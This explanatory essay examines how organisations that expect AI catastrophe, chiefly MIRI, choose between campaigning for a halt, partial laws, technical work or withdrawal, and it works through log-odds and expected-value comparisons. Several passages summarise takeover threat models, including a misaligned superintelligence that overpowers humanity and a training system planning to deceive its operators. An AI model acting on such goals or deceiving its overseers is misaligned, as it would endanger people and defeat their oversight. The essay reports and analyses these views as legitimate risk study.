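# How organisations that expect catastrophe choose their policy goals

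## The choice facing groups that expect AI catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that advanced artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone. It campaigns for governments to stop the development of such systems, but doubts that the campaign will work. In a strategy update published by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, in January 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

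MIRI campaigns on those terms because it ranks its options against one another, as the second half of that statement shows. A plan's poor chance of success counts against it only if there is a better plan, so a group that sees only long shots has reason to back the least bad of them. This holds only if the group has ranked its options correctly and backing a long shot does no damage itself. People who share much of MIRI's worry dispute both points. Bourgon also argued that even if policymakers rejected a halt for now, the work could set precedents and lay groundwork for them to use later, for instance after a major AI disaster that humanity survived.

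### What these groups expect, and why

Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* sets the threshold at AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI would not be surprised if companies built it in two or five years, but would be surprised if they took more than twenty. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as researchers' shorthand but is now used more widely. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a 2023 forum on AI by asking participants for their P(doom), and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*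 (2026) described an online panic that September as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

The fullest popular case for expecting disaster is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the steps of their argument. Engineers do not write a modern AI system by hand. They run an optimisation process over trillions of words, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. A system trained to succeed at hard tasks comes to act as though it had goals, much as a chess program guards its queen. These need not be the goals its makers had in mind. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up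 craving ice cream. A superintelligence with accidental goals would have little use for people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict with them, since it could think thousands of times faster and copy itself in minutes. Engineers might discover the fault only once the system was too powerful to correct, and they would then have no second attempt.

Kraus takes this argument seriously but finds it unproven. He points out that nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, or how much public alarm and better safety methods will have changed the world before anyone builds a superhuman system. People who answer those questions differently give very different estimates of the risk. In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said he believed the chance that everyone dies was about 50% (Irving (2026), *We Won't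 Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to the introduction to his 2026 Hinton Lectures (Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees no chance that AI will wipe out humanity, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in September 2026 (*Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*).

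These people were not all answering the same question. Irving spoke of everyone dying, while Christiano spoke of AI systems taking control if companies behave in a certain way. But their estimates do differ, and the difference affects strategy. Someone who puts the danger at 10% expects the world to survive on its current course and can work on reducing the risk, but someone who thinks disaster is the most likely outcome needs the world to change course and has a harder choice about what to demand.

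### How MIRI came to campaign

MIRI reached its present position after giving up several others. Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Its official purpose in those years, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky came to think that the assumption about morality was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it built communities of people who cared about existential risk, then moved to theoretical work it called Agent Foundations. In 2017 it began alignment research that involved more engineering.

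In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. During that time its staff wrote up why they thought the situation was dire, and Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" post. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research.

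Bourgon attributes that move to two changes. MIRI had long considered an international agreement to stop AI development so obviously difficult that it placed more hope in alignment research, despite poor progress there. Then OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, which made the time left for research look shorter. Most of MIRI's researchers gave forecasts for human-level general AI in a poll that autumn, and the median was nine years. Officials and the public were also more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected, and the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd, appeared to be moving. MIRI could therefore adopt a halt as a goal without thinking it likely, as long as it seemed more promising than alignment research, whose prospects were falling.

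MIRI says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

### The options

A group that expects AI catastrophe can demand policies it thinks would be enough to prevent one, demand policies it thinks it can win, work on technical fixes, or withdraw. It can also divide its effort among these options.

A group's ask is the policy it publicly demands. An ask is sufficient if the group says that meeting it would avert the catastrophe. MIRI's sufficient ask is a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day). Yudkowsky described the minimum in *TIME* in 2023 as an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement with real powers of enforcement. MIRI's governance researchers later compared four ways governments might respond to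 advancing AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI repeated this finding in a June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026).

A partial measure is a policy its supporters think helpful and winnable but not enough alone. If a group's forecast of catastrophe is right, a law that passes but falls short leads to the same outcome as no law, unless it buys time or makes a stronger law easier to pass. MIRI still does some work on partial measures. If governments will not impose a moratorium, its preferred fallback is an off-switch, the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt if they later decide to. MIRI (2025) reported in an appeal for donations that its staff also joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. The difference between a group that asks for a sufficient policy and one that asks for a partial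 measure is therefore often in what it prioritises and what it says in public.

Some people inside and outside MIRI still defend technical work. In a footnote to the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the decision to put policy and communications first. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A reader who replied to the post estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same intellectual background, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they had the wrong concepts, and then progress came suddenly.

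That objection challenges a premise the whole strategy depends on, that researchers will not solve alignment in time. A defender of MIRI's approach granted in the same discussion that the case for government intervention would be much less compelling without it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold an especially strong form of the premise. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

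The remaining option is to withdraw. Someone who thinks the outcome is settled might prefer to spend their remaining years on family or on problems with better prospects. In the 2024 update, Bourgon called giving up a mistake. He thought it equally mistaken to pile up optimistic assumptions and think as if the world were more hopeful than it is. He argued that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people in touch with reality would be better placed to use it.

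### Wanting, asking and predicting

People who argue about these groups often don't distinguish between what a group wants, what it asks for and what it predicts, but in MIRI's case the three differ.

MIRI wants humanity to develop superintelligence eventually. Bourgon wrote that the institute would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if this never happened, and MIRI says on its home page that it seeks to delay superintelligence "for as long as necessary". But it asks for an indefinite halt, which makes it sound more opposed to the technology than it is. One reason it asks for this is that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to resume. Soares has suggested that researchers instead try to enhance human cognition or emulate whole human brains on computers, partly because officials could more easily judge whether those projects had worked.

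What an organisation asks for is easily mistaken for what it wants. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked whether the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute still fit if the new plan was to call for an indefinite global ban on research into machine intelligence. The commenter described MIRI's policy request fairly, but not its hopes for the technology.

MIRI's leaders predict that governments will probably not act in time. They can seem fatalistic to someone who mistakes that prediction for a preference, or naive to someone who thinks they ask for a halt because they expect governments to agree to one. A person can consistently want aligned superintelligence, ask for a halt, and predict that neither will come. Whether it is honest to campaign hard while making that prediction is a fair question, but a separate one about how the group speaks to its audience.

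### What MIRI claims about its chances

Bourgon's January 2024 statement was narrow. He was assessing whether policy efforts would "save us", which is a harder test than whether governments would adopt a policy, since they could sign a halt and then fail to enforce it. He gave no number, so he could have meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He compared policy only with the plans that MIRI knew of. He called success unlikely but didn't rule it out, and the same update mentions "a glimmer of hope" in the previous year's public debate. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI called persuading governments to shut down frontier AI development the most viable path. The two statements are consistent, because a plan can be more viable than the alternatives and still be unlikely to succeed.

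Later statements keep to this position. One of the key points for newcomers in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. In December 2025 MIRI told donors that the outcome would be lethal if nobody changed course, but that the situation was "not hopeless". Soares told Exame in 2026 that the book's title should be read like a warning that a bus going over a cliff will kill its passengers. He allowed that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but said that sensible people stop the bus before they argue about the exact probability.

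The most recent figure also comes from Soares, who put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50% in an interview published in October 2026. He added that he did not think extinction inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). MIRI's leaders evidently do not share one estimate, as Yudkowsky has sounded far gloomier. Kraus recalls him telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

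These figures set only an upper limit on the odds of a halt. Soares's forecast comes true if somebody builds a sufficiently dangerous AI within ten years and it then kills everyone. The remaining probability, something under one half, covers every way of escaping that outcome: a halt that works, slower progress in AI than he expects, an unforeseen success in alignment, or a mistake in his reasoning. On MIRI's own account of its prospects in 2024, a working halt within the decade would make up only a small part of that remainder.

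## How to compare options when every chance is small

MIRI defends its campaign by ranking it above the alternatives, though it expects all of them to fail. To rank such plans, a group needs a way to measure small chances and a rule for comparing them. Two reasonable-looking measures can rank the same pair of plans in opposite orders. Numbers below without a named source are illustrations, not estimates of any real policy.

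### Odds, bits and the logistic curve

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p) for an event with probability p. A 50% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and doubling the odds adds one bit. Even odds are zero bits, a 1% chance is about −6.6 bits, and a 99% chance is about +6.6 bits.

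If you plot log odds along the bottom of a graph and probability up the side, you get an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. It is almost flat on the left, where success is nearly impossible. It is steepest at 50% and almost flat again on the right. People who say a project has a logistic success curve are assuming that steady work moves it along the bottom of this graph at a steady rate. Each unit of progress then multiplies the odds by the same amount, but the probability barely moves for a long time before climbing quickly.

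| Chance of survival | Log odds, in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky explained the idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its boss shows no interest in whether thieves could trick the drones into handing over money. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to help, and argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. The odds against the company might be 1,000,000 to 1, and tactful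 advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. Rounded to one decimal place, the chance of success is 0.0% both before and after. To reach 10%, the odds would have to improve by a factor of more than 100,000. That is about 17 doublings, or bits, and the advice provides a little over two. Coral adds that if the company had started with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

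Coral concludes that people have to give up on what they can't save, and that Amber might do better to back a different drone company with a different boss. This is sensible advice for an investor with other companies to choose from, but humanity has no second project to move to. In his 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky used the same curve to argue for carrying on, counting each doubling of the odds of survival as an achievement.

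### What a bit is worth

The expected value of a plan is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the plan with the highest expected value is the one that makes survival most likely. An improvement of one bit doubles the odds of survival, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 67%. Both improvements are the same size in log odds, but the second raises the probability of survival by about 17 times as much.

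A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that maximising the chance of survival and maximising its log odds can also lead to different choices of plan. Suppose one plan gives a flat 0.5% chance of survival, and another depends on a coin toss that gives 1% on heads and 0.1% on tails. The coin toss gives humanity a better chance on average, 0.55%, but its log odds average −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the flat 0.5%, so someone who maximised average log odds would turn it down. That person would also have a reason to avoid information. If they already faced the coin toss and could find out how it had landed, their average chance of survival would stay at 0.55%, but their average log odds would drop by 0.8 bits.

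Defenders of log odds reply that the measure is a short-run guide for someone who will act many times, and they compare such a person to a careful gambler. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of losing it all has a positive expected value, but someone who takes ten such bets in a row has about one chance in 840 of ending with any money. A gambler who expects more opportunities does better to stake a fraction of the money each time and try to multiply it. The defenders say that people whose chances are very poor should likewise collect improvements that multiply together, then switch to counting percentage points once they reach the steep part of the curve.

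The table shows why this could work. If the chance of survival starts at 1% and seven projects each add one bit, it rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and finally 56%. The order of the projects doesn't affect the total. Without any one of them, the chance would be 39%, so each adds 17 points as long as the other six happen. But a group that judged its work only by the immediate change in probability might never start, because the first project adds only about one point.

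A pessimist can't rely too heavily on this argument, though. A forecast should already include the progress the forecaster expects, so someone who expects the other six projects to succeed should put the chance of survival above 1% today. A person who sincerely says 1% must think that most of the other bits will never arrive, or that bad news will cancel them out. For that person, an extra bit adds about one percentage point to the chance of survival in most futures and 17 in a few.

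This objection doesn't apply to another use of log odds, which is helping people with very different forecasts talk to each other. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% and another puts it at 20%, and a breakthrough persuades them to lower their estimates to 98% and 10%. Measured in percentage points, the second researcher thinks the breakthrough was ten times as valuable as the first does, but measured in log odds, both think it was worth roughly one bit. Similarly, two people picking a combination lock in the dark can agree that discovering one digit is 3.3 bits of progress, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten, and so they disagree about how much work is left.

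The betting argument holds only when each opportunity ahead would multiply the odds by a small amount, so it fails if a single success could raise the probability by a large amount. A halt would be such a success, because governments either impose one or they don't, and its supporters think it would improve humanity's prospects enormously. A group comparing a halt with other policies therefore has to go back to ordinary probabilities.

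### Comparing two asks

The basic calculation for an ask is:

expected gain = (chance of adoption × rise in survival if adopted) + side effects

Side effects are any changes the campaign causes besides adoption of the policy it seeks. For example, the campaign might make the group look foolish or make a milder law seem reasonable. For now, we can set them at zero and suppose that a halt has a 2% chance of adoption and would add 45 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. A more modest law has a 40% chance of adoption, but supporters and critics disagree about whether it would add half a percentage point or four.

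| Ask | Chance of adoption | Rise in survival if adopted | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 2% | 45 points | 0.9 points |
| Law that helps a little | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Law that helps more | 40% | 4 points | 1.6 points |

The law is twenty times as likely to pass as the halt (40% against 2%). If the law adds half a point, the halt still has more than four times its expected benefit, but if the law adds four points, its expected benefit is nearly twice the halt's. The two are equal when the law adds 2.25 points. That is also the average of 0.5 and 4, so someone who thought the two estimates equally likely would have no reason to prefer either ask. Two people who agree on the chances of passing can therefore choose opposite campaigns because they disagree about how much a partial measure helps. MIRI thinks that every course short of a halt leaves an unacceptable risk,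 which puts it near the half-point estimate.

This example also shows how averaging log odds can mislead a group. Suppose survival starts at 1%. A halt would raise it to 46%, a gain of 6.4 bits, but with a 2% chance of success the expected gain is 0.13 bits. The weak law would raise it to 1.5%, a gain of 0.6 bits, and with a 40% chance of success the expected gain is 0.24 bits. The weak law scores higher, even though the halt campaign adds more than four times as much to the overall chance that anybody survives. The error comes from converting to log odds before averaging. If the group first works out the overall chance of survival under each campaign (1.9% for the halt and 1.2% for the law) and then converts to log odds, the halt scores higher.

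A group using the formula to decide where to spend its effort should count only the part of the chance that its own campaign adds. If governments have a 1.5% chance of agreeing to a halt without the group and a 2% chance with it, the campaign is worth 0.5% of 45 points, or about 0.2 points. The same discount applies to the law, and it could be larger if many other groups are already lobbying for that law.

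Because the main effects are so small, side effects can easily be as large. If a loud campaign for a halt lowered the chance of passing the law that adds four points from 40% to 35%, the loss would be 0.2 points, more than a fifth of what the group hoped to gain from the campaign. If the campaign instead made the law look moderate and raised its chance to 45%, the group would gain the same amount. Passing the law might also raise the chance of a later halt, perhaps because inspectors would already be in place. An increase from 2% to 4% would add 0.36 points to the law's value, which is more than the half-point law is worth by itself. A weak law could also satisfy the public and make a halt less likely.

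### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

Someone who expects to lose may reason that their effort only matters if things are better than they look, and that they should plan for that case. This argument can be sound. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is so hard that nothing will help, a 10% chance that it is so easy that everyone survives anyway, and a 10% chance that it lies in between, where good work could decide the outcome. Effort matters only in the in-between case, so it makes sense to ask what would work best there. A plan that would raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points in that case raises it by three points overall.

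The reasoning goes wrong when people stop multiplying by 10% and act as if they lived in the in-between world. They might spend all their savings or break with allies for a plan that has a nine in ten chance of making no difference. People can design a plan for an unlikely world, but they should take into account how unlikely it is when deciding how much to risk on the plan.

People who work on existential risk often multiply the risk they remove by the average value of the future. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out that the futures they save may not be average. Humans may be becoming steadily more peaceful, or they may always be prone to violence. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so asteroid defence saves average futures. Nuclear war is more likely if people are violent, so work to prevent it disproportionately saves futures in which they are violent.

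Suppose, for example, that the two possibilities are equally likely and that a peaceful future is worth 100 units and a violent one 10. Nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending the violent world and a 1% chance of ending the peaceful one. An asteroid defence then saves futures worth 55 on average, while preventing a nuclear war saves futures worth about 14. If violent futures were worse than nothing, the danger of war would act, in Trammell's comparison, like a fuse that cuts the power before the house burns down. One reader doubted that such distinctions would matter much in practice, arguing that people generally seek what makes them happy and that the value of the long-run future depends mostly on broad facts like that. Trammell agreed that a full analysis might support this view, but thought that somebody had to do it.

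In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise "maxipok", the principle of maximising the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. They object that other early decisions, such as which values people build into powerful AI and how they design the first global institutions, could also permanently determine how good the future is. The objection is stronger when survival is already likely. If the chance of survival is 90%, making it certain would raise the expected value of the future by only a ninth, and improving the future for the survivors may add more. If the chance is 1%, it could in principle rise a hundredfold, which gives a pessimist good reason to put survival first.

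Trammell's question applies to policy as well. A world whose governments agree to a halt would differ from today's in other ways. A terrible accident may have frightened them, in which case they might have found another way to stop without the treaty, and it adds less than it seems to. Or the great powers may have learned to check each other's promises, and the treaty would hold better than today's sceptics would guess. The 45 points in the formula should therefore apply to the worlds where governments adopt the treaty.

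Combining assumptions also quickly shrinks a plan's expected benefit. Suppose a plan works only if the leading companies agree to cooperate, present safety methods keep working on much stronger systems, and a clear warning comes in time. If each of these has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the plan would add 50 points when all three hold, it adds 0.05 points in expectation, a quarter of what the weak law adds. People seldom notice this because they usually adopt the assumptions months apart, and each time they can tell themselves that all is lost if the assumption is false.

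The product can be larger if the assumptions support one another. If companies that cooperated were also likely to share safety methods and report warnings, each later assumption might have a 50% chance given cooperation, and the joint chance would be 2.5%. A 2% chance that a halt is adopted might likewise combine a 20% chance of persuading the American government, a 20% chance that China then agrees, and a 50% chance that the two can settle on terms. A campaigner who quotes a figure for a halt should be able to say which steps it includes.

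### When the pessimist may be wrong

Few pessimists are completely certain of their own reasoning. Someone might be 95% confident in a view that gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, and put the other 5% on a view that gives it a 60% chance. The pessimistic view contributes 0.95 percentage points to the overall chance of survival (95% of 1%), and the optimistic view contributes 3 (5% of 60%). The total is 3.95%, about four times what the pessimistic view alone implies, and about three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the pessimistic view is wrong.

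An estimate of a 1% chance of survival can be too high by at most one percentage point, but it could be too low by dozens. So a person who starts from a very low estimate and allows for error will usually end up with a higher one, even if they think surprises are more often bad than good.

The pessimist should allocate effort by its marginal effect, meaning the difference that a little more work makes, weighted by the chance that the picture is true. The optimistic picture holds three quarters of the total chance of survival, but it shouldn't get three quarters of the effort on that basis, because most of that survival would happen without any help. Suppose a project adds one bit in either picture, which doubles the odds of survival. In the pessimistic picture it raises survival from 1% to about 2%, and 95% of that gain is 0.93 percentage points. In the optimistic picture it raises survival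 from 60% to 75%, and 5% of that gain is 0.75 points. The optimistic picture therefore accounts for a little under half of what the project achieves.

Projects that work in only one picture are easier to judge. Since the person thinks the pessimistic picture is 19 times as likely, a project that works only in the optimistic one has to add more than 19 times as many points to be the better choice. A law that added half a point only in the pessimistic picture would beat a safety technique that added nine points only in the optimistic one, but it would lose to a technique that added ten.

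A pessimist who allows for error in their forecast has a reason to prefer plans that help across a range of forecasts. Allowing for error also weakens the case against partial measures. A law that would be useless if alignment is nearly impossible might raise the chance of survival by ten or fifteen percentage points if alignment is only fairly hard, and the pessimist would have to count part of that gain in the law's average benefit. A halt can add at most 40 points if the chance of survival is already 60%, as in the optimistic forecast.

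### Why a losing side takes risks

Variance is the spread of possible results around their average. A side that is winning wants little variance, since surprises can only threaten its lead, while a side that is losing badly wants more. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* draws this idea from card games, in which a player with a losing hand plays for the few cards that could still win.

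The logistic curve shows how large the effect can be. A plan might be equally likely to multiply humanity's odds of survival by eight or divide them by eight, so that its average change in log odds is zero. If the chance of survival starts at 1%, success raises it to 7.5% and failure lowers it to 0.1%, so the average rises to 3.8%, because the chance has much more room to rise than to fall. If it starts at 99%, the same plan lowers the average to about 96%.

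Economists have looked for this behaviour in contests. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two kinds of lift and must announce the weight before trying it. Only the best successful lift of each kind counts. A heavier weight gives a better result if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so announcing one is a riskier choice. Most studies of risk in contests have to infer it from how much results vary, but here the researchers could see what each athlete intended to lift.

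Athletes just behind the leaders took more risk. Between first and sixth place, the announced weight rose by 1.8 kilograms, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. It fell further down the ranking, and beyond seventeenth place it was no different from the leader's. Genakos and Pagliero note that this is consistent with athletes being less likely to catch up the further behind they are. They also cite earlier research in which mutual funds doing badly by midyear took on more volatility, and losing football teams made riskier substitutions.

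These results support the theory only up to a point. A group that puts the chance of survival at 1% resembles the lifter in twentieth place more than the one in sixth, and lifters that far back don't gamble more than the leader. That may be because a lifter in twentieth place can still care about finishing fifteenth, whereas extinction allows no such partial success. The evidence is also mixed. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports on a natural experiment in which professional teams had clear incentives and started from unequal positions. Teams with "nothing to lose" did not take the extra risks that theory predicts. None of this research shows that gambling is wise, because it only describes what competitors do.

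Political scientists have studied a more dangerous version, in which one person takes the gamble and others suffer if it fails. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled a leader who knows far more about a war than the citizens do. The citizens can't tell whether starting it was a good decision, so they judge the leader by how it ends and remove one who loses. That threat deters reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue a fight that well-informed citizens would end. Peace would mean losing office, and fighting on might still bring a victory, so the leader has little more to lose by continuing, even though soldiers and civilians could lose a great deal.

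Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders can gamble this way even when everyone has the same information. In their model, a leader cares only about keeping office and needs majority support, and each supporter is more likely to stay loyal the better the war goes. The leader's chance of keeping office, plotted against the outcome of the war, forms an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Leaders near the bottom of the curve seek risk, while those near the top avoid it. Their main example is Germany, whose leaders launched unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1917 knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

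Unlike these leaders, members of a group that expects AI to kill everyone expect to die with everybody else if they fail. They have no office to protect, although an organisation that relies on its campaign for donations has a similar but weaker interest. The danger comes mainly from the group's forecast. The plan that multiplies or divides the odds of survival by eight looks excellent to someone who puts the chance of survival at 1%. Someone who puts it at 80% would expect the same plan to lead to either 97% or 33%, an average of 65%, which is 15 points lower than without the plan. A pessimist who acts alone on a mistaken forecast imposes the loss on everyone else.

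Doubting one's own forecast gives some protection here. The person who was 95% sure of the 1% picture would still gain on average from this gamble, but they would lose on average if they put more than about a third of their confidence in the 60% picture. A high-variance plan is also different from a long shot. A failed campaign for a halt might waste only the effort and leave the world much as it was. It resembles the submarine offensive only if failure does serious damage, for example by discrediting a law that would have helped, and people who think that law would have saved them have the most to lose.

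## Death with dignity: Yudkowsky's 2022 argument

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" post, which he presented as a new strategy for MIRI. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero, and he proposed that people who shared this forecast stop fixing their hopes on survival and aim for something they could achieve. He did not conclude that they should gamble on desperate plans, and he warned them against assuming the problem away or abandoning their ethics.

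### A goal within reach

The argument starts from the forecast that humanity will not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Yudkowsky gave an example of how catastrophe might happen. He thought AI researcher Chris Olah's work on what happens inside neural networks could at best allow somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to warn that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what they could do, find that nobody knew, and carry on because the warning was uncertain and rival companies were close behind.

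People who think humanity has almost no chance of survival may struggle to keep working, because doubling a tiny chance leaves it tiny. Yudkowsky described this as going "from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested, mainly for the emotional effect, that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. He defined dignity as an increase in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit, however low they were to begin with. People could still earn another bit even though humanity probably would not survive.

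He ranked several versions of the end of the world on this scale. In the worst, nobody tries to find out what the AI is planning. In a slightly better one, researchers try to produce a warning but fail because the newest system stores its numbers in a different format and they have no time to adapt. In a better one again, the managers hear the warning and have reasonable grounds for going ahead. Better still is the version in which DeepMind and its rival Anthropic understand the danger and hold back, but Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world.

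Everyone dies in all of these scenarios, but the same preparations would help if the forecast were wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that if the problem proved easier than expected, people's ability to take advantage would depend on how much dignity they were already on course to die with. He told readers not to count on this, because when engineers misunderstand something fundamental about rockets, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

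Yudkowsky also relied on the ordinary meaning of "dignity". He was glad that MIRI had worked on alignment, because it would have been much sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. He claimed that asking what is dignified gives the same answer as calculating the odds, only faster. That may often be true, but a brave gesture that doesn't improve the odds can seem more dignified, in the ordinary sense, than dull administrative work that does. An organisation that adopts the slogan has to keep the technical definition in mind, or it may choose projects for how noble they look.

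### Why this is not resignation

Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to read "death with dignity" as an invitation to accept the end calmly, because giving up would lower the odds of survival. He wrote that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity, as long as they don't deceive themselves about the likely result. He also told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because if the public came to associate the forecast with people who couldn't control their emotions, its believers would be in a worse position to act when an opportunity came.

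Yudkowsky said he was trying a little less hard than before. He had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and had partly burned himself out. He accepted the burnout because effort matters most on the steep part of the success curve. This argument relies on ordinary probability, since a bit of dignity counts the same anywhere on the curve.

Some readers moved towards resignation anyway. One proposed "civilisational hospice", in which people would keep trying to delay the end while that was feasible, then turn to making the remaining time good. Yudkowsky allowed himself some rest on similar grounds, but comfort adds no dignity in his technical sense unless it helps people keep working.

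### "If this fails, we're all dead anyway"

The mainline is the course of events a person thinks most likely. Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail on the mainline. This person wants to act as if the scheme will work, because if it doesn't, everyone is dead anyway. Their assumption is a comfortable improbability, an unlikely belief adopted because the alternative is unpleasant. Yudkowsky replied that this person has stopped trying to save the real world and is trying to save an imaginary one that is easier to save.

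Someone who bets on an unlikely scheme can reply that if humanity survives only in the worlds where the scheme works, those are the only worlds worth planning for. Yudkowsky instead thought that the surviving worlds were mostly ones where people faced the facts, improved their poor chances where they could, and were ready when something unexpected went right. Something unexpected could go right in many ways, so it is more likely than the particular miracle that one person has chosen to bet on.

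Yudkowsky had already given an example of such readiness in a September 2021 conversation, which MIRI published that November. He wanted somewhere to work with perhaps five trustworthy people on machine-learning projects they would never publish. He thought any world lucky enough to get an alignment breakthrough would probably need such a team to use it, and he didn't know how to set one up.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about the surviving worlds, it wouldn't follow that realism is the best policy. Suppose 1,000 worlds are in danger. In 990 of them people prepare realistically, and ten of those worlds survive. In the other ten people stake everything on one scheme, and one survives. Ten of the eleven surviving worlds were realistic, but the worlds that relied on one scheme survived about ten times as often. Someone choosing a plan needs to know how often each kind of plan succeeds, and nobody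 has any record of that for a danger of this kind. Yudkowsky's point about the many possible openings is relevant to how often realism succeeds, but the advantage shrinks if each opening needs its own preparation.

Yudkowsky also thought that people never stop at one comforting but improbable assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that if it's true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it isn't, and the joint probability of their assumptions soon becomes tiny. If there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, a person would get to make exactly one. He offered no evidence beyond his own experience that people behave this way. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't apply to someone who writes down each assumption with its probability and multiplies them, which a group could require its members to do.

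Yudkowsky then argued that clever schemes are less likely to work than they seem. He thought that in alignment, as in rocket design and computer security, far more can go wrong than anyone foresees. A scheme that even he thought should definitely work might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. Applying the same discount to both schemes gives nearly these figures. If "definitely" means 99%, reducing it to 50% divides the odds by 99, and dividing the odds of the 40% scheme by 99 leaves about a 0.7% chance. That is still more than zero, and could be better than any alternative. The discount also applies to cautious plans in the same field, so it is a reason to expect less of every plan, and anyone considering a scheme still has to compare it with the others.

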